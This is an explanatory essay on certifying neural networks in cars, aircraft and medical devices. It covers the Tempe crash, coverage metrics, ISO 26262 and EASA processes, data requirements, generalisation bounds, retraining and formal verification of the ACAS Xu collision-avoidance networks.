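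Networks that learn from the same examples can also behave very differently in situations the examples leave out. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, trained several networks of different sizes to suggest how a car should move. The same motorway data served as the "specification" for all of them, and it contained no cases of a car moving left into a vehicle beside it. They then calculated the highest sideways speed that each network could suggest with a vehicle on the car's left. The maximum was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11, more than four times as high, for another that was only slightly larger.

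Developers accept these weaknesses because they have no adequate written alternative. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules can only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples are needed to complete the definition. They conclude that a car may need machine learning to recognise such things. This is a good argument against banning networks from perception, but it doesn't show that any particular network is safe enough.

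It also applies to fewer tasks than it might seem. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use a network only where a programmed component could not acceptably meet the safety requirement. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian, so engineers can instead specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and build that with radar or laser sensors and ordinary software.

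The written alternative is safer for the pedestrian but may be more dangerous for the car behind, because it can brake unnecessarily and cause a crash. SMIRK's network is there to prevent this unnecessary braking.

### What failed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that much of the problem lay in rules people had designed, rather than in what the software had learned.

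The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software made of the woman as the car approached at about 45 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
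| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The sensors had detected her in good time. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, and by a rough calculation it could have stopped in about 42 metres within its normal braking limits.

The software failed to predict where she was going. It assigned goals to objects according to their classification. It expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane, and "other" objects to stay where they were, but it gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It also stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

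The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although it explains in its final report that the software could predict a path across the road from a person's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The software never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

The *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't identify which parts of the software Uber had trained. It describes assigning goals and discarding old positions as features of the design, and a reviewer can read and challenge such rules. Anyone who saw that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks could have objected that people cross roads elsewhere too. The central reservation at the site even had signs forbidding people to cross. The missing goal was a mistake in the requirements, like the rule that delayed the A320's spoilers in Warsaw, and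 hazard analysis is meant to catch such mistakes.

The changing labels, however, are typical of a trained classifier that encounters something unlike its training examples, such as a person walking beside a bicycle. Developers usually train the component that classifies objects. If Uber's classifier was a neural network, no reviewer could have found that weakness by reading the network.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

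Measures other than better software could also have prevented the death. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The person in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its system.

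### Why reviewers cannot read a network

In hand-written software, traceability links lead from a requirement to particular lines of code. For a neural network, they can lead from the requirement to a description of the necessary data, and then to the images. But training uses all the images to adjust all the weights, so no single weight corresponds to the requirement to detect children or to cope with snow. A reviewer therefore can't check either requirement by reading the weights.

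As a substitute, Cheng and colleagues proposed linking individual neurons to the input features that activate them. They achieved this only partly in their motorway study.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that readable logic would be valuable even without a specification. Everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so anyone reading a detector's logic could spot bad reasoning. Interpretability research tries to recover something people can read like this. Some methods explain one decision, for example with a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced it most. Others describe the whole network, such as with a decision tree that approximates its behaviour.

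An explanation can be convincing but wrong. Some systems learn to justify an answer as a person would. Salay and Czarnecki reject these justifications as safety evidence because they don't describe how the network reached its answer.

Heat maps can already help an assessor find faults. The National Academies want engineers to check which parts of an image a network relies on, and to change the backgrounds of test images to see whether the network's output changes. If a bear detector's heat map is brightest over the snow, the network has probably learned the wrong thing. A map that is brightest over the bear is much weaker evidence that the network has learned to recognize bears, because it shows which pixels mattered in one image but not how the network used them. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that explanation methods still needed to improve.

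*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traced how a language model's internal features combined to produce its answers to particular prompts. The researchers tested some of these accounts by altering the features and observing the effect. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Explaining individual answers also cannot establish what an assessor of a braking system needs to know, which is whether any input within the operational design domain could trigger a dangerous mechanism.

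*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) still lists lack of explainability among five main limitations of the networks that cars use for perception. The paper does not treat it as directly hazardous, but it undermines traceability and limits safety validation, and engineers who can't debug a network may not discover how it fails. For now, interpretability can give an assessor reasons to reject a network or test it further, but it can't replace a code review.

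Large written programs can also be too complex for anyone to understand fully. The consultant who read parts of the Therac-25's code could not rule out faults in two of its functions, and modern systems are much bigger. The standards therefore limit complexity in advance. ISO 26262 calls for components of limited size whose parts are closely related, and an assessor can reject code that is too tangled to review. A reviewer can also pick any line and ask which requirement it serves.

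A network is harder to divide into parts with distinct functions. Salay and colleagues note that even if researchers find such parts in a trained network, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. They recommend using networks only for individual components, such as a detector, and advise against training one network to steer a car directly from its sensor data. The objection does show that a signed review of an enormous program may be weaker evidence than it looks, which is a reason to be stricter with written software.

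### What coverage measures in a network

Running the toy network's four-line program on a single image gives full structural coverage. Every line runs, and the program's only visible decision, whether the loop has another layer to process, is true for each layer and false after the last.

The calculation changes if engineers write out every unit as separate code. Cheng and colleagues first consider units that use the inverse tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. The more common tanh function has a similar shape. Neither function has a branch, so one test achieves full MC/DC however many units the network has.

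Programmers can write ReLU as an "if" statement, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. A network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Cheng and colleagues conclude that MC/DC is intractable for such a network because the number of possible branchings grows exponentially.

That claim is too strong if MC/DC has its usual meaning. Each "if" contains only one condition, so the tests just have to turn each unit on and off at least once, which might take only a few inputs. Testers could never try every pattern of on and off units, but DO-178C doesn't require them to try every path through hand-written software either.

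The number of possible patterns can also be much lower than the maximum. The toy network's two units could in theory produce four patterns, but with positive inputs they can't both be off, so only three occur. If a network has 300 units in one layer and just two inputs, geometry limits it to 45,151 patterns. Geometry doesn't lower the maximum in this way for images, because they have far more inputs than the layer has units.

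Coverage is therefore achievable, but it no longer serves its main purpose. In written software, unexercised code helps engineers find a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. If no test activates the 217th unit of a network, engineers have no requirement to consult and can't tell whether the unit matters.

Researchers have proposed measures designed for networks, such as neuron coverage, which is the share of units that at least one test activates. In the toy network with its original weights, the inputs 0.5 and 0.8 give unit A a value of 0.2 and unit B a value of 0.3, so this single test achieves 100% neuron coverage even if the network's answer is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki also mention a version of MC/DC adapted to networks. They suggest that such measures could serve the purpose of the original ones, but present no experiments on whether the measures help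 to find faults.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated sets of test inputs while deliberately increasing neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers.

The defects in these experiments were wrong answers to artificially altered inputs, so the results may not apply to ordinary road scenes. They are still strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target. DO-178C already forbids writing tests from the code just to raise a coverage figure, and generating images to activate more units is much the same practice.

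### When some tests always fail

Requirements-based testing works on a neural network because testers can compare its outputs with the right answers without reading its code. But Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 treats every failed software test as serious, at every assurance level, and a trained network normally gets some of its test images wrong.

The standard is more tolerant of hardware than of software, because nobody can eliminate random hardware failures. Developers of hand-written software can correct every error they know about, so they have no excuse for leaving one in. A network has an error rate, as hardware does, but its errors aren't random, so an identical spare would make the same ones.

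The team could add the failed images to the training data and retrain the network. Those images would then no longer be an independent test, and the retraining could introduce new errors. If the team leaves the errors in, it has to justify an acceptable error rate and show that the rest of the system can tolerate the errors.

A passed test also needs more scrutiny than usual. A bear detector that relies on snow will pass every test in which the bears stand in snow. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want developers to analyse why a network passed or failed, which again requires them to interpret the network.

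### How much of ISO 26262 survives

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the software part of ISO 26262's first edition, 34 of which apply to individual components. They sorted these into techniques that a team could use unchanged on a trained component, techniques that needed adapting, and techniques that did not apply.

Testing at boundary values works unchanged, as does fault injection, in which engineers might break connections or alter weights at random. A walk-through of the code needs adapting. About 40% of the techniques did not apply, including a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a network. The "highly recommended" techniques that remained usable were mostly those for the lower assurance levels, where a failure would do less harm.

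Salay and Czarnecki's later assessment of 83 methods is more informative because it separates the effects of two obstacles. They asked which methods would still apply if a component had no specification, and which would still apply if people could not interpret it. Their scoring counted highly recommended methods twice as much as recommended ones and averaged the results over the four assurance levels. They use "verification" to mean reviews and analysis of the design and code, excluding testing.

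| Component | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has no full specification and is hard to interpret, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight, still apply to it.

Two researchers produced these figures by judging each method either applicable or not. A partial specification, such as a limit on a pedestrian's height, would make some of the methods they ruled out partly usable. The weights also reflect how strongly the standard recommends each method, which may differ from how many dangerous faults the method finds. But the pattern is plausible, because testers can work without seeing inside a component if they know what it should do, while reviewers need to understand its logic.

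Engineers in the Swedish car industry came to a similar view. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg and colleagues held monthly workshops with industry experts, in a project whose partners included AB Volvo and Volvo Cars. They also reviewed the research literature and surveyed people who worked on safety-critical systems elsewhere. In their view, the workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of" deep neural networks.

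The finding that about 60% of the component-level techniques can be used or adapted sounds milder than this, but it doesn't reflect how much each technique matters. Borg and colleagues single out source-code review and structural coverage as inapplicable. Developers of conventional software rely heavily on both to show that the code does what it should and nothing else, so losing them matters more than losing several rules about variable names.

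The workshops are weaker evidence than the method-by-method count. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the workshops were informal and that other researchers could not easily repeat them. Some participants' employers also wanted to use neural networks, which gave them an interest in seeing the standard change.

ISO 26262's 2018 edition still doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, although a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, gives guidance on machine learning in cars. Salay and colleagues had suggested rewriting the standard's requirements around the purpose of each technique. The rule about variable names, for example, exists to make code clear enough for people to find mistakes in it. A network's developers could skip that rule if they offered another way of finding mistakes. The data is the obvious place to start, since it now contains most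 of the specification.

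## Assuring the data, the training and later retraining

Between 2019 and 2021, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked out a development process that controls a network's data the way DO-178C controls requirements and code. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that descends from requirements through design to code, then rises through the tests at each level. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W instead. Its middle peak is a check of the trained network before engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.

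| Step in the W | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the system must do and in which conditions, then derive requirements for the network |
| Data management | Write data requirements, then collect, label and divide the data |
| Learning process management | Choose candidate designs, measures of success and the training set-up |
| Model training | Train the candidates, compare them and pick one |
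| Learning process verification | Evaluate that network on test data kept out of training |
| Model implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification | Test the converted network's accuracy, speed and memory use |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirm that the data met its requirements and that the team used it properly |
| Requirements verification | Check the whole system against its requirements |

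"Inference" means running a trained network on new inputs. EASA has since built these steps into a non-binding, 283-page Concept Paper. EASA's proposed third issue extends the paper to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

### The airport-sign recogniser

Pilots have to read airport signs while taxiing. Red signs carry mandatory instructions such as "do not enter", and yellow signs give information. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* takes a network that finds these signs in camera images through most of the W-shaped development process. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, did this work for a hypothetical product.

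They imagined three uses for the same network. It could read signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them (level D), brake the aircraft when the crew ignores a "do not enter" sign (level C), or help steer an aircraft with no pilot (level B or A). They built the level D version first.

Its operational design domain was normal light and clear visibility. The system had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, with a precision of at least 95%. The team derived the network's requirements from this. The network would receive images of 128 by 128 pixels and had to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high.

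A geometric calculation shows that these requirements conflict. To see 20 degrees to each side, the camera needs a view at least 40 degrees wide. If the view is square, a sign one metre tall is only about 2 pixels high at 75 metres, and it reaches 10 pixels at about 18 metres. So either the camera needs a higher-resolution image or the 75-metre requirement must be dropped. Dmitriev and colleagues say they picked the system's numbers arbitrarily, so the mismatch did no harm, but in a real project this calculation would expose the conflict before anyone had collected an image.

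The same calculation also sets a requirement for the data, because the images must show signs from the distances at which the network has to recognise them. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) specified images from 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres for the later level C version. They wrote similar requirements for airports, weather, time of day and camera position, and tagged each image with the requirements it served. A tool then listed the images for each requirement and the requirements for each image, which restores traceability, but only as far as the data.

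A list like this lets a reviewer find mistakes without inspecting the network's weights. The published counts for fair weather, rain, snow and fog add up to 480, but the set has 552 images, so 72 apparently have no weather tag. The data requirements also call for fog and snow, although the system's requirements still specified clear visibility. In the level D tests, the network could pass a test on a poor-visibility image by reporting no sign. A reviewer would need to know whether the system must work in the foggy conditions shown or may report no sign.

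### More combinations than images

The level C data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, three distances, three camera heights and three sideways offsets. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. There were 552 images, so at least 744 combinations had none. Distinguishing ten types of sign would raise the number of combinations to 12,960.

The data set covers rare conditions least well. Of the 552 images, 218 show Boston, 48 show snow and 72 show the afternoon. If these conditions occurred independently, only two or three images would show a snowy afternoon in Boston, and those would have to cover 27 combinations of distance, height and offset.

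A simulator can fill the gaps quickly. The team's software produced about 30 labelled images a minute, so 20 images for every combination would take about 14 hours. But the dataset would then contain as many snowy images of San Diego as of Boston, and the network's average score on it would no longer reflect its performance in service. To work out an overall error rate, developers therefore need a separate score for each condition and an estimate of how often that condition occurs.

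Simulated snow may also differ from real snow in ways that affect a network's output. The grid contains only the conditions somebody thought of, and nobody listed a dirty lens or a sign half hidden behind a fuel truck.

### Keeping test images away from the developers

The level D team generated its images in a flight simulator and settled on a set of 500. It shuffled them and used 55% for training, 15% for validation (comparing versions during development) and 30% for the final test. It also hand-labelled about 50 real frames from YouTube videos filmed in cockpits.

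The shuffle weakened the test because the software had photographed each sign from several positions. Near-identical pictures of one sign could end up in both the training and test sets, so a network that had only memorised the sign would pass.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, used a stricter rule for a network that finds runways during landing. All images from the same landing had to go in the same set, either training or test. They also proposed that a separate certification team hold the test images, run the network on them and report the results to the developers. If the network failed, the team could describe the general conditions in which it failed, but the developers would never see the images.

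The sign team's network scored above 99% on the validation images but lower on the test images, so the team studied its mistakes. Most came from having too few training images of some condition, or from errors in the simulator set-up that put the box around a sign in slightly the wrong place. The team repeatedly corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed. Its precision on the synthetic and real test images together was then above 99%. These corrections surely improved the network, but the synthetic images no longer gave an independent test.

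There were too few real images to show that the network met the requirement of at most 5% errors. Even if it had made no mistakes on 50 independent signs, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim that its error rate was below about 6%.

Configuration control during training is much easier to get right. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, also from Xwing, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) record the training code, the starting weights, the random seeds, the hardware and the exact version of every image and label. They give each file a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that they can detect any change. These records let them repeat the training and get the same network file, byte for byte.

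### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A test score is an estimate, and a generalisation bound limits how much worse the true error rate can be. Suppose developers choose among *M* possible networks by measuring their errors on *n* examples, drawn independently and at random from the conditions of use. With probability at least 1 − δ, all *M* networks satisfy

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

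The sign recogniser had about 150 synthetic test images. If the team had tested a single finished network on them, *M* would be 1. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the margin is √((ln 20)/300), or about 10 percentage points. A network that got 1% of the test images wrong would have a true error rate of at most 11%. If the team had tried 20 finished networks on the same images and kept the best, the margin would grow to 14 percentage points.

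Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantee the test results provide. Retraining in response to test failures weakens that guarantee more, because the developers could have ended up with any of a vast number of networks, depending on which failures they saw.

Developers would like to apply the bound to the training data, which is more plentiful. But training could in principle produce any setting of the weights, so *M* must include them all. Ten million weights of 32 bits each have 2<sup>320,000,000</sup> possible settings. With the sign team's 275 training images, the margin comes to about 635, so the true error rate is at most 63,500 percentage points above the measured one. This bound is correct but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage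 points would take 44 billion images.

More refined bounds depend on how complicated the trained network is, measured for example by the size of its weights, instead of counting every network equally. They can be far tighter, but for large networks many still allow an error rate above 100%.

### Distribution shift

The bound also assumes that the test examples come from the same mix of conditions as the inputs in service. Suppose a sign recogniser misses 1% of signs in fair weather and 30% in snow. If a tenth of the test images show snow, it misses 3.9% of signs in the test. At an airport where half the images show snow, the same network misses 15.5%. Testing on more images with the old mix would not reveal this higher rate, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 3.9%.

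An engineer who has separate scores for snow and fair weather can recalculate the total for a new airport, but can't account for a condition that was missing from the test. The sign recogniser's synthetic test measured performance on simulator images, and the bound doesn't account for the difference between simulator and camera images.

Durand and colleagues reduce the shift by restricting where the aircraft flies. They train on all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline serves, plus alternates for diversions, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This is a sensible use of an operational design domain, but a runway can still change after training, for example when construction workers move its threshold. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires a check that live inputs match the development data. A runtime monitor should perform this check.

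### The same network on the aircraft's computer

Developers train networks on powerful machines and then convert them to run on smaller ones. The conversion may round the weights to fewer digits, merge layers or remove units that seem unimportant.

Rounding a network's weights during conversion can undo its training, as the toy pedestrian network shows. After one training step, its output for the pedestrian rose from 0.55 to 0.68. Suppose it reports a pedestrian whenever the output is above 0.6. If the conversion rounded every weight to the nearest half, 2.036 would become 2, −0.9775 would become −1 and 0.599 would become 0.5. These are the weights from before training, so the output would fall back to 0.55 and the network would not report the pedestrian. Real conversions round far more finely, but they round millions of weights.

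Gariel and colleagues therefore want developers to measure accuracy on the converted network or show that its difference from the original is acceptable. The sign team skipped this step and tested only on a PC, reasoning that conventional methods already cover the move to new hardware. Those methods do cover timing and memory, but accuracy needs its own test because the converted network is a slightly different function.

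For the runway detector, Durand and colleagues required fewer than one failure in 10,000 approaches. They ran the network at simulated distances and approach angles, chosen to find the boundary between success and failure, and estimated 58 failures in 10,000. They had stopped the calculation early, after 33 iterations, to illustrate what to do when a network falls short. One remedy was to improve the network, and another was to narrow the operational design domain by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it worked better.

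### What MLEAP found

EASA's Concept Paper does not always identify a method that can meet the objectives it sets. To look for methods, the agency commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from the risk consultancy Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. In May 2024, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP*.

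They tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. The target for transcription was to get no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise and accents, and the target for inspection was to find 95% of the damage.

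The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no method it tested could isolate even some of them. The methods all gave fuzzy information that an expert had to interpret. The experiments on speech gave no helpful results. Part of the difficulty is logical, because measuring how completely a data set covers the world requires already knowing everything the world contains. Belkacem and colleagues also describe a trade-off between matching the real mix of conditions and including enough rare cases for a network to learn from.

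Generalisation bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks. Some measures based on weight size were negatively correlated with generalisation. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task did not clearly improve generalisation.

Most methods for verifying robustness, meaning steady performance when inputs change, could verify a network only near particular inputs. Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests, mathematical analysis and expert judgement. In their six-step development process, a team returns to the data when the trained network misses its targets, and may return to the design when the network performs worse on the aircraft's hardware.

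Two of the three partners belong to or sell to the industry that wants these systems approved, and Numalis sells a tool for analysing networks, so the negative findings are more believable. Given these findings, the W has a gap at its most important step. A developer can follow the process faithfully and still have no accepted measure of whether the data is complete enough.

### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

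Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a similar process in 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. It has six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to deploying the component. Unlike the W, it produces a safety case for the network, built from the written argument and supporting evidence that complete each stage. An assessor can then see, for instance, both why the developers think their data is balanced and the record of their checks.

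The developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, followed AMLAS, which requires verification data that the people training the network have not used. They therefore kept the images of the child and the construction worker for final verification.

ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance for AI in road vehicles, also begins with a safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes it from the perspective of engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm. The guidance adds a safety analysis of the data set itself, in which engineers work out how a gap in the data could lead to a hazard. It links every safety requirement for the AI system to specific data requirements, and those back to the safety requirements. After release, it calls for monitoring and a new approval of any modified AI system before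 that system returns to the road.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how to derive requirements using the example of hands-off driving, which should be available only on suitable roads such as motorways. If the software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may offer hands-off driving there. One of their requirements is that the software classify its location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the software would make 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is so much stricter that the 99% figure is redundant. The example is meant only as a proof of concept, but it shows how easily a percentage that sounds demanding can be a poor safety requirement.

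### Why retraining is harder than changing code

Engineers can often limit the effects of a code change to a few modules and repeat only the tests for those modules. Retraining a neural network can change its output for any image, because the network uses many of the same weights to process every image.

The toy network is big enough to show the problem. With the threshold at 0.6, its training step fixed a missed pedestrian. Now take a second patch, with measurements of 0.9 and 0.7, that shows a signpost. The original network gave it 0.55 and correctly reported no pedestrian. The retrained network gives it

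$$0.599 \times (2.036 \times 0.9 - 0.9775 \times 0.7) \approx 0.69$$

and the car brakes for a signpost. The signpost played no part in the training step. Its score changed because it uses the same weights as the pedestrian.

An average score can hide such exchanges. Suppose a network gets 300 of 10,000 test images wrong, and after retraining it gets 250 wrong. It may have corrected 50 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 200 and made 150 new ones. The average improves equally in both cases, but in the second an assessor would want to see the 150 images, especially if they all show children. Developers should therefore rerun the whole test set after every retraining and compare the old and new versions image by image and condition by condition.

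Engineers can limit the disturbance by freezing most of the layers and retraining only the last few, though these still affect every output. When version records let a team reproduce the old network exactly, the team can change one ingredient at a time to find the cause of a new error, and can return to the old version if it cannot fix the error.

Repeated retraining also wears out the test set, so a network that changes every few months needs a continuing supply of fresh test data.

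### Approving a change before it exists

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain them, for example on scans from a new model of scanner. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how they can do this without a new application each time, by submitting a plan along with the device. The plan sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers the December 2024 version.

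In the scanner example, the plan would identify the new scanner type, explain how the maker will gather and label the scans, and set the accuracy that the retrained network must reach on both old and new scanners. If the agency authorises the device with its plan, the maker can later release a network that meets those terms. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the August 2025 version of the guidance covers all three main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

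The FDA thus reviews the method of retraining instead of the retrained network. This helps because the maker has to commit to its pass mark before it knows the results. But the agency won't see a new error that the planned tests miss. A plan that requires only a minimum average accuracy would let through the network with 150 new mistakes, so a plan's value depends on how finely the maker divides the test cases.

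Recall data gives some reason to worry about the tests. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that most recalls involved products without clinical validation. According to MedTech Dive, the study covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had 182 recalls between them, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

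Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar association among 903 devices, with recalls more likely for those missing information about their clinical studies. Incorrect use was associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

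Both studies found associations, and devices that go through clinical trials may differ from the rest in other ways. A measurement error could also come from the original training, a later update or the ordinary code around the network. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether retraining is as risky as the changes behind most software recalls in the 1990s. The early timing suggests that many of the faults were present at or near the start, and a change control plan that reuses weak initial tests would miss the same kinds of faults.

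### Better networks or better records?

These practices may not build quality in. The FDA has long warned against trying to test quality into code, and the sign team's work looks much like that, since they trained a network, tested it, studied the failures, added images and tried again. Version control alone doesn't improve a network. If a bear detector has learned to look for snow, perfect records only let its developers reproduce the mistake exactly. Gariel and colleagues call their own framework "a set of common sense steps" and no "magic recipe".

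Durand and colleagues go further and argue that certification does not require most of the training records. They say an assessor needs the finished network and the certification data, much as one qualifies hardware by testing it. They consider records of the training data good internal practice. Their argument would suit their company, which wanted such a network approved, but the point about evidence is fair, since many different training runs could produce an equally good network.

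Product testing then has to provide nearly all the evidence, which is a problem. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 approaches takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure, and the real test images came from nine flights. The rest of the evidence comes from simulation, which requires evidence that the simulator resembles the world. An assessor who knows nothing about the training data also can't tell whether the test images were new to the network.

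The better argument for building quality in is that the data serves as the network's specification. When the sign team found too few images of some condition, or misplaced bounding boxes, it was correcting that specification, and a review of the data requirements could have caught some of those gaps before training. Hazard analysis and requirements reviews do the same early work for written software. But a data review works only for conditions that people can name in advance, and it gives no control over which features the network learns from the images.

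The level C version of the sign recogniser gives a rough idea of how many objectives are hard to meet with a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives in addition to those for level D. They met 14 directly and 4 by testing the trained model instead of the final code. The remaining 5 included tracing the detailed design to requirements and measuring structural coverage. They could justify these 5 only by adding a second network and a monitor that rejects the output when the two networks disagree. The second network had a different design, programming language, simulator and developer. This makes both networks less likely to misread the same sign in the same way, but no step in the W proves that they won't.

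## Proving limits on a trained network and guarding it with ordinary software

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical formula, so engineers can prove that it behaves a certain way for every input in a region, including inputs nobody tested. Where they cannot prove enough, they can write ordinary software that checks the network as it runs and can override it. Researchers have tried both methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu suits these methods unusually well because it exists both as a table of correct answers and as networks that imitate the table.

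### A table squeezed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". The advice depends on seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers calculated the best advice for a grid of situations, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts, and stored the results in a lookup table.

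*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adds that the table had already been shrunk about 180-fold, and that the latest models of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advice and time to lost separation. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Together, the networks need less than 3 MB.

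This compression makes the system harder to check. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for all the situations between the entries, and could be wrong in any of them. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all had gone well, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 500,000 encounters.

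### A proof by hand

A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper. Let both inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose *y* is a steering command that must never exceed 2.5. The quickest method tracks the range of each number through the network. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it allows both units to reach 2 at once. The first can reach 2 only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, and the second only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is −1.

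A more exact method considers separately whether each unit is on (passing its sum through) or off (giving zero). In each case the ReLU functions disappear and leave a simple sum:

| First unit | Second unit | *y* | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> | 2 |
| On | Off | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2 |
| Off | On | *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

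Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 2 and the command stays within its limit. No tighter bound is possible, because *y* equals 2 whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1. If the limit had been 1.5, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.

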